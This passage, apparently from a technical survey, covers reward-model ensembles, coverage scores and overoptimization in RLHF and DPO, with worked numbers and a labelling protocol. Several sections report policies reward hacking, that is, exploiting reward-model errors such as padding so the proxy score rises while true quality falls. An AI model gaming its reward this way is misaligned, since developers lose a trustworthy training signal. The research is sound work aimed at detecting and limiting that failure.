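| | Baseline | Other dataset response | Candidate response 1 | Candidate response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Model 2 | −2.1 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.5 |
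| Model 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Standard deviation of raw scores | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.95 | 3.88 |
| Standard deviation of differences | – | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

After the subtraction, the models nearly agree about the other dataset response and the first candidate response, although their raw scores made them appear to disagree about everything. Their predictions for the second candidate response still range from 0.6 to 3.0 above the baseline. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these predictions correspond to a 65% to 95% chance that people prefer it to the baseline. The average standard deviation is 0.7 for the candidate and 0.1 for the data, a ratio of 7. A real measurement would average over hundreds of prompts.

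### What to vary between members

Different sources of variation among reward models reveal different gaps in the preference data. Consider a reward that is linear in detail and length, and suppose that in every comparison one response is one unit longer and one unit more detailed than the other. The labels then determine only the sum of the two weights, say 1. If people care only about detail, the true weights are 1 for detail and 0 for length, so an answer that gains a unit of length and loses a unit of detail should lose 1 point.

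If every member starts with both weights at zero, gradient descent changes the two weights equally, and each member ends up with about 0.5 for both. All members then predict that padding makes no difference, and resampling the data doesn't help because every resample contains the same kind of pair. If the starting weights instead vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, training preserves the difference between each member's two weights, so the predictions for padding have a standard deviation of 0.7. Random starting points therefore make members disagree about what the data leave undetermined, as long as training doesn't erase their effect. For this reason, *RewardUQ* penalizes its ensemble members for moving far from their random starting points. But the 0.7 depends on the choice of starting weights, so disagreement scores from ensembles with different initializations are not comparable.

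Resampling is useful when informative pairs exist but are rare. In the earlier example, where 100 of 10,000 pairs contrast length with detail, linear models trained on different resamples would disagree roughly ten times as much about padding as about longer, more detailed answers, which matches the leverage scores. Varying the pretrained model matters because models trained on different text may represent different features of a response.

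### Cheaper ensembles

Training and running five full reward models takes about five times as much compute as one. The alternative that needs the least compute is to train several small output networks, or heads, on the same fixed embedding. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared one reward model with three linear heads to an ensemble of three separate models. Each of these models had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. PPO reached a similar true reward with either, and the model with three heads needed one epoch of training instead of three. But the experiment used the ensembles only as a training signal and did not test whether disagreement among heads shows where data are missing.

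Low-rank adapters are small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. In the experiments in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026), the adapters made up 0.5–1.5% of the parameters. At that size, three adapters add at most about 5% to the memory needed for the model's weights, while two more full copies would add 200%.

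Sharing parts of the model across an ensemble saves resources, but the members can't disagree about anything the shared parts leave out. If a fixed embedding is the same for a correct answer and one with a wrong date, every head gives the two answers equal scores. Adapters can change the internal representation, so they may learn to distinguish the two answers, but they all start from the same pretrained model.

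### Early experiments with ensembles

In the first test on language reward models, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained an ensemble on resampled preference data, initializing each member's final layer differently. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its disagreement was only weakly correlated with its error. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same language model, and suggested pretraining several models.

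Ensembles did better as protection against overoptimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true reward falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two conservative rules. One takes the lowest score from any member, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average score. In the example with three models, the second candidate response has the higher average, at 1.8 above the baseline compared with 1.5 for the first. Under the lowest-score rule, the first response ranks higher, by 1.3 to 0.6.

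The experiments used best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a "gold" reward model provided the true reward. Neither conservative rule led to overoptimization, even with 25% of the labels wrong, while plain averaging did at that noise level. With PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. These results are indirect evidence that the reward models disagree strongly on the responses that optimization exploits.

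*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that training a policy to score higher under one reward model did not necessarily raise its score under another trained on the same data. The data therefore allowed the kind of difference between reward models that C_G measures. Ensembles of reward models from separate pretraining runs generalized better than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and both beat single models. This supports the explanation Gleave and Irving suggested. Even the more varied ensembles did not stop some kinds of reward hacking, because all their members made similar mistakes.

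### Confident agreement on a wrong score

Shared mistakes can come from the data or from the models. If annotators tend to reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, every member will learn to do the same. In the padding example, the labels were correct, but every member resolved the ambiguity in the same way. Adding members doesn't correct either kind of mistake. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy trained on it converges to the policy that is best for the biased average reward.

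Afrin and Shihab separate each model's error into a shared part and an individual part. If these parts are independent and there are J members,

variance of the ensemble's average error = shared variance + individual variance / J,

expected disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. The shared part doesn't appear in the second formula at all. Take four members with a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.04. Disagreement is 0.03, although the average score has an error variance of 1.01. With no shared error and an individual variance of 1, disagreement is 25 times higher and the error variance is only 0.25.

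No other calculation on the scores can detect the part of the error that all ensemble members share. Adding any function h of the response to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so the scores are equally consistent with either split between quality and error. A developer needs outside evidence to detect the shared error, such as human judgments or answers that a program can check.

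Afrin and Shihab also estimated how much independent information a real ensemble provides. They scored responses from two small language models with four reward models: two based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma 2B and one on Mistral 7B. The four provided about as much information as 1.5 independent models. This implies an average error correlation of roughly 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The estimate may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another reward model, and they prove that noise in such a reference model is indistinguishable from an error shared by the whole ensemble. Two candidate reference models had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

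On mathematics problems with known answers, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 responses. Averaging the models' scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over single models, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8. Penalizing disagreement showed no clear further benefit, giving only one more correct choice than plain averaging on 120 test problems. The test was narrow because the generator got only 3% of its answers right.

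Afrin and Shihab then tried using disagreement to select training data. Starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they ran three rounds of DPO on prompts with high disagreement and compared the result with DPO on the same number of random prompts. In three training runs, disagreement-based selection scored higher on a separate judge by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average difference is 0.023, with a 95% interval of −0.023 to 0.069, so the result is null but does not rule out a useful benefit. With only three runs, the exact two-sided test they used could not have produced a p-value below 0.25. The preference labels also came from the ensemble's own average score, so the new data could not have corrected an error shared by its members.

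### Missing data and noisy labels

Members can also disagree because the labels are noisy and too few. Suppose people choose each of two kinds of answer half the time. If a member learns the reward gap between them only from n direct comparisons, its estimate has a standard error of about 2/sqrt(n). Members trained on different resamples would differ by about 0.63 with ten comparisons and 0.06 with a thousand. In this case the data already contain both kinds of answer, and more labels on similar pairs would resolve the disagreement.

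One way to tell the two causes apart is to train one ensemble on a quarter of the data and another on all of it. If disagreement halves with the full data, it is behaving like sampling noise, and more data from the same source will keep reducing it. If it stays the same, that suggests the source doesn't produce the comparisons needed. Dividing by disagreement on held-out data also helps, because noise that affects all pairs similarly raises both figures.

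Noisy labels can cause errors without causing disagreement. If a quarter of all labels are flipped at random, a 90% preference looks like a 70% preference, and a reward gap of 2.2 looks like 0.85. With plenty of data, every reward model will learn the smaller gap.

The predicted preferences provide another clue. Suppose three members give one response a 95%, 50% and 5% chance of beating the baseline, while all three give another response a 50% chance. The average is 50% for both. In the first case, the members' predictions disagree. In the second, people may be evenly split, or the members may all lack the information needed to predict which response is better, for example because the answer depends on a legal case missing from their training data. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separates unavoidable randomness from missing information in models that predict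 the next token, then divides the missing information into a part that ensemble disagreement can reveal and a part that it can't. Asking ten people to compare the second response with the baseline would settle the second case, because if nine of them agree, people aren't evenly split.

### An ensemble for DPO with an unknown data source

Barla and colleagues use disagreement to make DPO pessimistic when nobody can calculate mu(y|x). Unlike chi-squared preference optimization, their method, PEPO, doesn't require the data to come from pi_ref. It has three steps:

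1. Divide the preference pairs into separate subsets.
2. Train one DPO policy on each subset, using low-rank adapters and a loss that estimates reward gaps slightly more cautiously than usual.
3. Give each response a probability proportional to the *lowest* probability that any member gives it, after correcting for the arbitrary constant in each member's implicit reward.

Suppose there are three possible responses, no correction is needed, and two members give them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, 0.1, 0.4. The lower values for each response are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7. Dividing each by 0.7 gives the final policy's probabilities of 71%, 14% and 14%. The third response gets much less than its average of 25% because only one member gives it a high probability.

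To sample from this policy, one draws a response from either member and accepts it with probability equal to the lower of the two members' probabilities for that response, divided by the probability from the member that produced it. The chance of accepting a draw is 0.7 here and falls as the members disagree more. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could answer "I do not know" when it fails to accept any response within a set number of attempts.

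Separate subsets make the members' errors more independent. If each member has a 25% chance of underrating a given response, at least one of three will underrate it 58% of the time, and at least one of 16 will 99% of the time. But each additional member leaves less data for the others, so Barla and colleagues recommend the smallest ensemble that is reliably pessimistic.

Their regret bound depends on the mean ratio of the policy one hopes to match, but one can use the method without knowing that ratio. The proof covers only the case where each response has its own independent reward, and the number of preference pairs needed to reach a given regret grows with the square of the number of possible responses. With 10^1500 possible texts, the bound is useless, and the theorem would require more than 24,000 reward models, whereas the experiments used two or three.

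A small simulation shows the advantage of learning from the dataset instead of pi_ref. The best of three responses made up 93% of the data but only 0.025% of pi_ref's output. Chi-squared preference optimization penalized that response because pi_ref rarely produced it, while PEPO identified it as the best given enough data.

Barla and colleagues also trained language models on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off when the ensemble was large enough. At each method's best epoch, PEPO's win rate was 76.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 87.2% for Mistral 7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for chi-squared preference optimization. The researchers applied the lowest-probability rule token by token to save time, so the theorem doesn't directly cover these runs. The results also don't show that ensemble members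 disagreed most about the responses missing from UltraFeedback, and combining several models may help for other reasons.

### When disagreement and distance conflict

Disagreement among reward models can rise while embedding distance falls. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on UltraFeedback using DPO with beta at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They scored its answers to school mathematics problems with an ensemble of three smaller reward models, trained on resamples of the same data. As beta increased, average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09. The cosine distance between the answers and the average UltraFeedback response, measured in one reward model's hidden layer, fell from about 0.175 to 0.163.

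This is not a contradiction, because an answer can be close to the average response and still differ from it in a direction that the dataset never compares, just as two candidates at the same straight-line distance had leverage scores of 1 and 100. However, three settings and one ensemble are very little evidence, since three unrelated numbers have a one in six chance of falling in increasing order. The disagreement figures also come from raw scores, so arbitrary constants may account for much of their size.

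Sahoo and colleagues conclude more broadly that a higher beta in DPO leads to more reward hacking later, but parts of their explanation conflict with their results. They write that a high beta pushes responses outside the reward model's training distribution, but they measured the responses moving closer to it. They attribute this to lower entropy, meaning less varied output, yet entropy was nearly the same in all three settings, at 0.81–0.82. They also state a proposition that entropy falls as beta rises, but their proof shows the opposite. Their measure of reward hacking is also unstable. It divides each reward by its starting value and reaches −3 million in one run, probably because a starting value was close to zero.

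## Testing whether a coverage score predicts errors

In the checkpoints that Sahoo and colleagues trained, ensemble disagreement rose while embedding distance fell, and only new labels could have shown which better predicted the reward model's errors. A coverage score should predict the *reward-model generalization gap*, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines as the mismatch between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's responses. Published work has only partly tested whether coverage scores predict this gap, so a developer who wants to rely on a score should run a small test first.

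### A test protocol

1. Choose at least eight candidates at different distances from the data. Include some that have the same KL from the reference policy but come from different training methods.
2. Have every candidate answer the same held-out prompts twice, and add one dataset response to each prompt.
3. Calculate the coverage scores and some simple baselines before anyone sees a label.
4. Ask people, or a stronger reward model, to compare the candidate's two responses with each other and one of them with the dataset response.
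5. For each candidate, calculate pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model and the judge prefer the same response. Have the same judge relabel some held-out dataset pairs, and calculate accuracy on those too.
6. Calculate the rank correlation between the coverage score and the fall in accuracy across candidates.
7. Pool the pairs from all candidates, sort them into five bins by coverage score, and compare the reward model's actual accuracy in each bin with the accuracy its scores imply.

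Step 4 needs both kinds of comparison. If a reward model scores all of a candidate's responses too high by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly against each other, so only comparisons with dataset responses reveal the error. Comparisons between the candidate's own responses matter for best-of-N sampling and further training, which choose among those responses.

With five candidates, the rank correlation is significant at the usual 5% level (two-sided) only if the ordering is perfect, while with eight, a correlation of 0.74 is enough. Checkpoints from one training run provide less evidence than their number suggests, because length, reward and distance from the data often rise together over a run, and almost any of them would then correlate with error.

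The test must compare the coverage score with baselines that take almost no compute, such as KL from the reference policy and average response length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models, and models with smaller KL budgets, extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length.

The third baseline is the reward model's own margin, the gap between the scores it gives two responses. If the reward model is calibrated, its choice agrees with the label with probability sigma(|margin|), so the average of this probability over pairs is its expected accuracy. Suppose the average is 80% for a candidate policy but the actual accuracy is 65%. A coverage score is worth computing if it predicts this 15-point shortfall, which can't be determined from the margins alone.

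### How many pairs to label

Suppose the reward model is right on 75% of dataset pairs and the developer wants to notice if accuracy falls to 65% for a candidate. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.75 − 0.65)² ≈ 326 pairs in each group.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The table shows how the number changes with the circumstances.

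| Situation | Pairs per group |
|---|---|
| Fall from 75% to 65%, separate prompts for each group | 330 |
| The same, with a 90% chance of detection | 440 |
| The same prompts in both groups, with a correlation of 0.3 between correct answers | 230 |
| Accuracy on dataset pairs already known precisely | 160, for the candidate only |
| A fifth of the labels wrong at random | 1,020 |
| Fall from 75% to 70% | 1,250 |

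Random label errors shrink the difference, which makes it harder to detect. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, true rates of 75% and 65% are measured as 65% and 59%. Taking many pairs from each prompt adds less information than taking the same number of independent pairs. With four pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 among them, a test that would need 330 independent pairs needs about 520.

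Eight candidates with 330 pairs each require 2,640 comparisons of each kind. This puts roughly 530 pairs in each bin and gives each bin's accuracy a standard error of about 2 points. The ranking of candidates is less certain. If two candidates' true accuracies differ by 2 points, the test will put them in the wrong order about 29% of the time.

### Other reasons for accuracy to fall

Training tends to make a policy's responses better and more alike, so people's preferences between them are weaker. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person picks the better of two responses 75% of the time if the reward gap is 1.1 and 65% of the time if it is 0.62. If training narrowed the gap by that much, even a perfect reward model's accuracy would drop from 75% to 65%.

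Having a second person label each pair helps separate this effect from reward-model error. Two people who each pick the better response 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of pairs, while two who each do so 65% of the time agree on 54.5%. If agreement holds steady while the reward model's accuracy falls, the reward model is the more likely cause. Distinguishing these agreement rates takes about 590 pairs per group, so this check requires more labeling than the original test.

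Differences between prompts can distort the results in a similar way. Djuhera and colleagues found that better prompts tended to get better responses, so a candidate tested on clearer prompts may look better covered than it is. Giving every candidate the same prompts removes this difference between candidates, but prompts can still differ between bins, because a hard prompt can produce both unusual responses and unreliable labels. Comparing well-covered and badly covered responses to the same prompt is a cleaner test.

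A judge that makes the same mistakes as the reward model can hide the errors completely. Suppose a candidate pads one response in 30% of pairs, and both the reward model and the judge score padded responses too highly. On those pairs, the reward model agrees with people 30% of the time and with the judge 80% of the time. On the other pairs, it agrees with each of them 75% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 61.5% when measured against people and 76.5% when measured against the judge, so a coverage score that correctly flagged this candidate would look like a false alarm.

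*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends checking whether a trained policy improves under independent tests, not only under the reward model used in training. It also advises tracking responses with unusually high reward but weak independent validation. In the protocol, human labels are most useful for these pairs.

Using questions with known answers avoids the problem of a biased judge. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked two reward methods against an answer key on 25,600 responses per run from a policy that changed during training. The calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual success rates, was 0.074 for the paper's method and 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same model. A developer could run the whole protocol this way with few resources, but the result would not measure errors of tone or style.

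### KL and overoptimization

KL is the baseline with the longest record. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by treating a reward model with six billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. It labelled comparisons for training smaller reward models, and Gao and colleagues then optimized a policy against each of those with PPO or best-of-N sampling. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that the gold reward followed

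- d × (alpha − beta × d) for best-of-N, and
- d × (alpha − beta × log d) for PPO,

where alpha and beta depend on the reward model and its data. The best-of-N curve peaks at a KL of alpha²/(4 × beta²) and returns to its starting value at four times that KL. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using N up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it on N up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. Few results in this area come from an advance prediction of that kind.

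KL therefore predicts overoptimization well for a single method and reward model, but the relationship doesn't hold across methods. PPO used far more KL than best-of-N for the same amount of optimization. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which raises KL harmlessly, and that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot. When they plotted gold reward against the score of the reward model being optimized, the two methods looked more alike. That score is another readily available baseline, and it may be harder to beat than KL when candidates come from different methods.

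The same KL can also be safe or harmful depending on the dataset. In these experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later fitted the PPO formula to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for length during training changed the curve but did not remove overoptimization, so length does not fully explain it.

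Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the size of the dataset. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

S × sqrt( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where S is the standard deviation of true reward among responses, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt. The term with M is a coverage result in its simplest form. In their model every response has an independent reward, so a response that appears in no comparison is worth no more, on average, than one picked at random. A policy can gain only by choosing among the 2M or fewer responses in the data, and the best of that many normal draws lies only about sqrt(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean. More KL than about log(pM) buys nothing and risks overoptimization.

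In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Aouad and colleagues raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in sqrt(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that reward, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M and 57.1% for a line in M. The 500-fold increase in M raises sqrt(log M) by only 40%. They increased M by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, with 300 comparisons each. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better prompt coverage, and M alone can't separate that from the effect of having more comparisons.

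### Coverage and the gap between online and offline training

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests whether coverage explains the difference in results between online and offline training. Online training samples new responses from the current policy and has a learned preference model label them, while offline training uses a fixed dataset. Both used the same loss, IPO, which is related to DPO, and an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model judged the results. On four datasets, online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak win rate.

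If online training works better because its data cover more responses, offline training on the same data should work as well. Tang and colleagues saved every batch from an online run, shuffled the batches, and trained offline on them, so only the order of the data differed. Overall, this improved little on ordinary offline training. Replaying the batches in their original order reproduced the online run, and light shuffling did not hurt performance.

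However, on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models, the shuffled data performed nearly as well as online data. The two performed equally well when the policy was trained simply to imitate the better of two responses. With larger policies, the gap between them narrowed on two of three tasks.

Tang and colleagues conclude that coverage alone can't explain the gap. If one policy from the online run wrote a tenth of the shuffled data, its density ratio to those data can't exceed 10, so the dataset covers it well in terms of coverage coefficients. IPO still didn't match that policy's performance. This is unsurprising, because the theoretical guarantee for DPO requires coverage of every policy that training could reach.

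In another of their datasets, both responses in every pair came from the finished online policy. The data therefore covered that policy perfectly, but offline training on them improved only slightly on the initial policy. Datasets with at least one response per pair from the initial policy worked better. For offline training, covering the initial policy seems to matter more than covering the policy that training should reach.

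None of this tests whether coverage predicts reward-model error, but one of their measurements comes closer. The preference model's accuracy on successive batches from the online run declined as the policy moved away from the original dataset. The measurement comes from single runs and doesn't adjust for responses becoming more similar in quality.

Tang and colleagues also used the trained policies as classifiers of preference pairs. Among offline policies, accuracy on the dataset had little correlation with win rate. A coverage score could therefore predict accuracy correctly but still fail to predict which policy people will like. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports the gain in a ground-truth reward after training separately from several measures of each reward model's accuracy. A developer who cares about the final policy should do the same in the protocol and add each candidate's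 win rate.

### Graph problems with known probabilities

Chen and colleagues compared KL with the reverse profile on the graph problems from their tournament, where they could calculate both exactly. A small transformer had to find a path through eight intermediate layers of four nodes. Two of those layers offered a choice between an even-numbered and an odd-numbered node, so every graph had four valid paths, but the data source produced only one of them for each graph. In the common type of graph, which made up 90% of the data, that path used the nodes whose parity matched the layer's number, and in the rare type it used the other nodes. The model could not tell the types apart because the type depended on the parity of a hidden subset of nodes.

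They recorded KL, the reverse profile and the rate of success within N attempts at successive checkpoints. KL and the profile predicted success about equally well for small N, but the profile predicted it better for large N.

To see why, suppose there are only two possible answers, and an early checkpoint gives each half the time, while a later one gives the common answer 90% of the time regardless of the graph.

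| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the data source to the model, in nats | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Reverse profile at 5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Success in one attempt | 50% | 82% |
| Success within ten attempts | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The later checkpoint is better for a single attempt, as KL predicts, and the early one is better for ten, as the profile predicts. Even with ten attempts, the later checkpoint fails on a third of the rare graphs, but this barely affects KL because those graphs are a small part of the average.

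The experiment measures success in sampling and checks answers with an exact rule. It uses no preference labels and no reward model that could be wrong, and it measures coverage in the reverse direction. Chen and colleagues also designed the task so that KL and coverage would diverge. The result shows that the tail of the density ratio can matter more than its average, but we don't yet know whether the same holds for reward error.

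### Forecasting error with DataCOPE

The closest published test on preference data is DataCOPE. *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?* (Sun, Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes it for forecasting the error of off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's average reward from data that another policy collected. Scoring a candidate with a reward model is one form of off-policy evaluation.

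DataCOPE trains an ensemble in which each member predicts a range of possible rewards. The variance among the members' average predictions measures missing information, and the average width of their ranges measures noise. An optional regression, fitted on held-out data with known rewards, converts the two into a predicted error. The regression would also suit the protocol, which could leave one candidate out of each fit to test whether the predictions hold for a new policy.

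Sun and colleagues tested the method on a rule for allocating donor livers that the United States introduced in 2002. They used transplant records from before and around the change to estimate survival under the new rule, then compared the estimates with actual survival. The two components, noise and missing information, together had a correlation of 0.71 with the error. The correlation was 0.65 for noise alone and 0.31 for missing information alone. Coverage relates to missing information, so most of the predictive power on these records came from noise rather than coverage. On a diabetes dataset, missing information was the stronger predictor, with a correlation of about 0.73 compared with 0.38 for noise.

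Their language model experiment used only missing information. They built nine preference datasets from the responses of three base models, each with three kinds of fine-tuning, and trained an ensemble on each dataset. Three language models then generated two responses to each prompt, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model labeled the better one. For each language model, the correlation between uncertainty and error rate across the nine datasets was about 0.9, and it rose to between 0.93 and 0.99 with three times as much data. By contrast, Gleave and Irving found only a weak relationship between disagreement and error on individual comparisons.

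Those correlations concern which dataset to use for a given policy. Even for that decision, uncertainty was less reliable for finer choices between datasets. At both dataset sizes, the same dataset had the lowest uncertainty for all three language models but the lowest error for only one of them. With the smaller datasets, choosing it for Llama 3 8B would have given an error rate of 6.9%, compared with 5.8% for another dataset.

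Someone comparing candidate policies on one fixed dataset needs to know whether higher uncertainty goes with more errors across models, and the published figures allow a rough test. Each of the nine datasets gives three pairs of language models, for 27 pairs in total. At each of the two dataset sizes, the model with higher uncertainty also had more errors in 17 of the 27 pairs, compared with the 13 or 14 expected from guessing.

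## Using coverage scores to decide what data to collect

A coverage score that ranks candidates only slightly better than guessing can still help a developer decide where to spend the next few hundred labels, because the developer can soon use those labels to check the score. The options for handling a poor score differ widely in how much labeling and computing they require. Reusing the dataset requires neither, and reweighting it requires only computing time. Restricting the candidate to responses that the data cover requires no new labels but gives up some of what training gained. The other options are to label new responses to the old prompts, label responses to new prompts, or relabel existing pairs whose labels are doubtful.

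| What the scores show | What to do |
|---|---|
| Good prompt and response coverage, and good accuracy on held-out pairs | Reuse the dataset |
| Uneven coverage, but pair weights that average about 1 and an effective sample size in the hundreds | Reweight the pairs |
| A few badly covered responses, and no money for labels | Restrict the candidate with a stronger penalty or an earlier checkpoint |
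| High density ratios, leverage and disagreement on familiar prompts | Label new responses to the old prompts |
| Good response coverage, but users ask about things the dataset lacks | Add prompts |
| Good coverage, but poor accuracy on held-out pairs | Relabel some pairs |
| *Conflict:* high density ratios, low leverage and disagreement | Label a small sample of the candidate's pairs, and reuse the dataset if accuracy holds |
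| *Conflict:* high leverage, low disagreement | Label a small sample, because the ensemble's members may share a mistake |
| *Conflict:* high disagreement, low leverage | Check for label noise by retraining the ensemble on a quarter of the data, then label the responses it disagrees about |
| *Conflict:* high effective sample size, but high ratios on the candidate's own responses | Trust the candidate's responses and label some of them |

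Relabelling helps only if the labels are the problem. If annotators get 20% of pairs wrong, taking the majority of three labels per pair reduces the error rate to about 10% at three times the price.

Scores often conflict because they measure different things. High density ratios with low leverage and disagreement may mean that the candidate gives familiar answers in different words, or that neither the embedding nor the ensemble detects what has changed. The developer can find out which by labelling pairs of the candidate's responses, but not by computing more scores of the same kind. If the reward model's accuracy on dataset pairs is already known, about 160 labelled pairs from the candidate are usually enough to detect a ten-point drop in accuracy.

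### A coverage gate and its thresholds

Steier combines several scores into a pass-or-fail test for reinforcement learning in general, called a coverage gate. At each step of the task, a classifier estimates the density ratios between the candidate's behaviour and the dataset's, and the developer caps them at a chosen maximum. The dataset passes if

- the effective sample size is at least 200 at every step,
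- the 99th percentile of the density ratios is at most 30, and
- the 95th percentile of the leverage scores is at most 0.5.

Steier describes these thresholds as practical defaults, not theoretical cutoffs, and recommends stricter ones where mistakes would be serious. If the dataset fails, Steier advises collecting more data where coverage is weakest and estimating a range for the candidate's value instead of trying to improve the policy.

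The survey illustrates the gate with an agent that moves around a 10 × 10 grid for 30 steps. A random policy supplies 5,000 episodes, and the candidate is trained pessimistically on them. The lowest effective sample size is 74, the 99th percentile of the ratios is 115, and the 95th percentile of leverage is 0.81, so the dataset fails all three tests. The developer then collects 200 episodes from the candidate, with some random moves added. The figures become 312, 21 and 0.42, and the dataset passes. Steier concludes that 200 targeted episodes achieved what thousands of random ones could not, but gives no figures for collecting more random episodes and releases no code or data for the example.

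Much of this improvement follows from arithmetic. If the candidate itself supplied 200 of 5,200 episodes, no density ratio can exceed 26, and the effective sample size is at least about 200. Any candidate will therefore pass the first two tests once the dataset contains 200 of its own samples and they make up at least a thirtieth of the total. Passing these tests does not show that 200 samples are enough to learn the reward.

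If the gate were applied directly to text, it would reject some harmless candidates and accept some dangerous ones. Token ratios multiply, so even with a mean ratio of 1.01 per token, the effective sample size of 10,000 responses drops below 200 after about 390 tokens. The candidate that invents court cases in 5% of its responses, however, would usually pass the first two tests, because most datasets of 10,000 responses contain no invented citations.

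The leverage test has a different problem, because its result would depend more on the size of the dataset than on the candidate. Steier calculates leverage for the dataset's own points and sums over the data instead of averaging, so with little regularization the average score is the number of features divided by the number of points. For an embedding with 4,096 features, that average is 0.82 with 5,000 points and 0.04 with 100,000.

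A version for text should calculate the coverage profile on the candidate's own responses, without a cap, and compare their leverage with that of held-out dataset pairs. It should look for the worst kind of prompt instead of the worst step. It then has to set its thresholds from labelled pairs, by finding the scores at which the reward model's accuracy starts to fall.

### Sampling from the current policy

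When the gate fails, the simplest source of new responses is the candidate itself. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why repeating this helps. Labels on the current policy's responses improve the policy, and the improved policy then writes responses that are more informative about the best policy. They call this the coverage improvement principle.

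The coverage in question is that of the optimal policy, pi*, under the KL-regularized objective. Kim and colleagues assume that every policy is proportional to pi_ref(y|x) × exp( theta · phi(x,y) ), where phi is a fixed embedding and theta a list of weights, and that pi* has this form too. Their coefficient C is the smallest number for which the features of pi*'s responses vary at most C times as much, in every direction, as those of the sampler's responses. If the sampler's weights are within a distance r of the optimal ones, C is at most exp(2r). After one round of DPO on n new pairs from the sampler, the new distance satisfies

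r_new² ≤ constant × C(r) / n,

ignoring a logarithm.

Suppose the constant divided by n is 0.005, C(r) is as large as exp(2r), and the starting distance is 3, which makes C about 403. The bound on the distance is 1.42 after the first round, then 0.29, 0.09 and 0.08 after the next three. Collecting all four batches from the starting policy would lower the bound only to 0.71. If the batches were a tenth as large, the bound after the first round would be 4.5, which is worse than the starting distance. The principle therefore holds only above a minimum batch size.

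The proof also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the labels reflect the preferences one wants to learn, that pi*'s responses vary in every direction of the feature space, and that C grows with distance in a regular way. Under similar conditions, any method limited to responses from the starting policy needs on the order of C/e² labels in the worst case to get within a distance e of the optimum. On-policy DPO needs on the order of the larger of R²/e² and C × ln(R/e), where R bounds the starting distance. Ignoring constants, if C = 400, R = 3 and e = 0.1, the limited method needs 40,000 labels and on-policy DPO needs 1,360. Both methods need roughly C labels before they learn much, because the starting policy rarely produces the best responses.

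For 4,096 features, the explicit factors in the theorem put the batch size in the tens of billions, so a developer can't use the theorem to decide how many labels to buy. A result about how to divide labels among batches is more useful. If coverage worsens quickly enough with distance, the best schedule starts with a large batch, shrinks the next few, and ends with a large one for precision.

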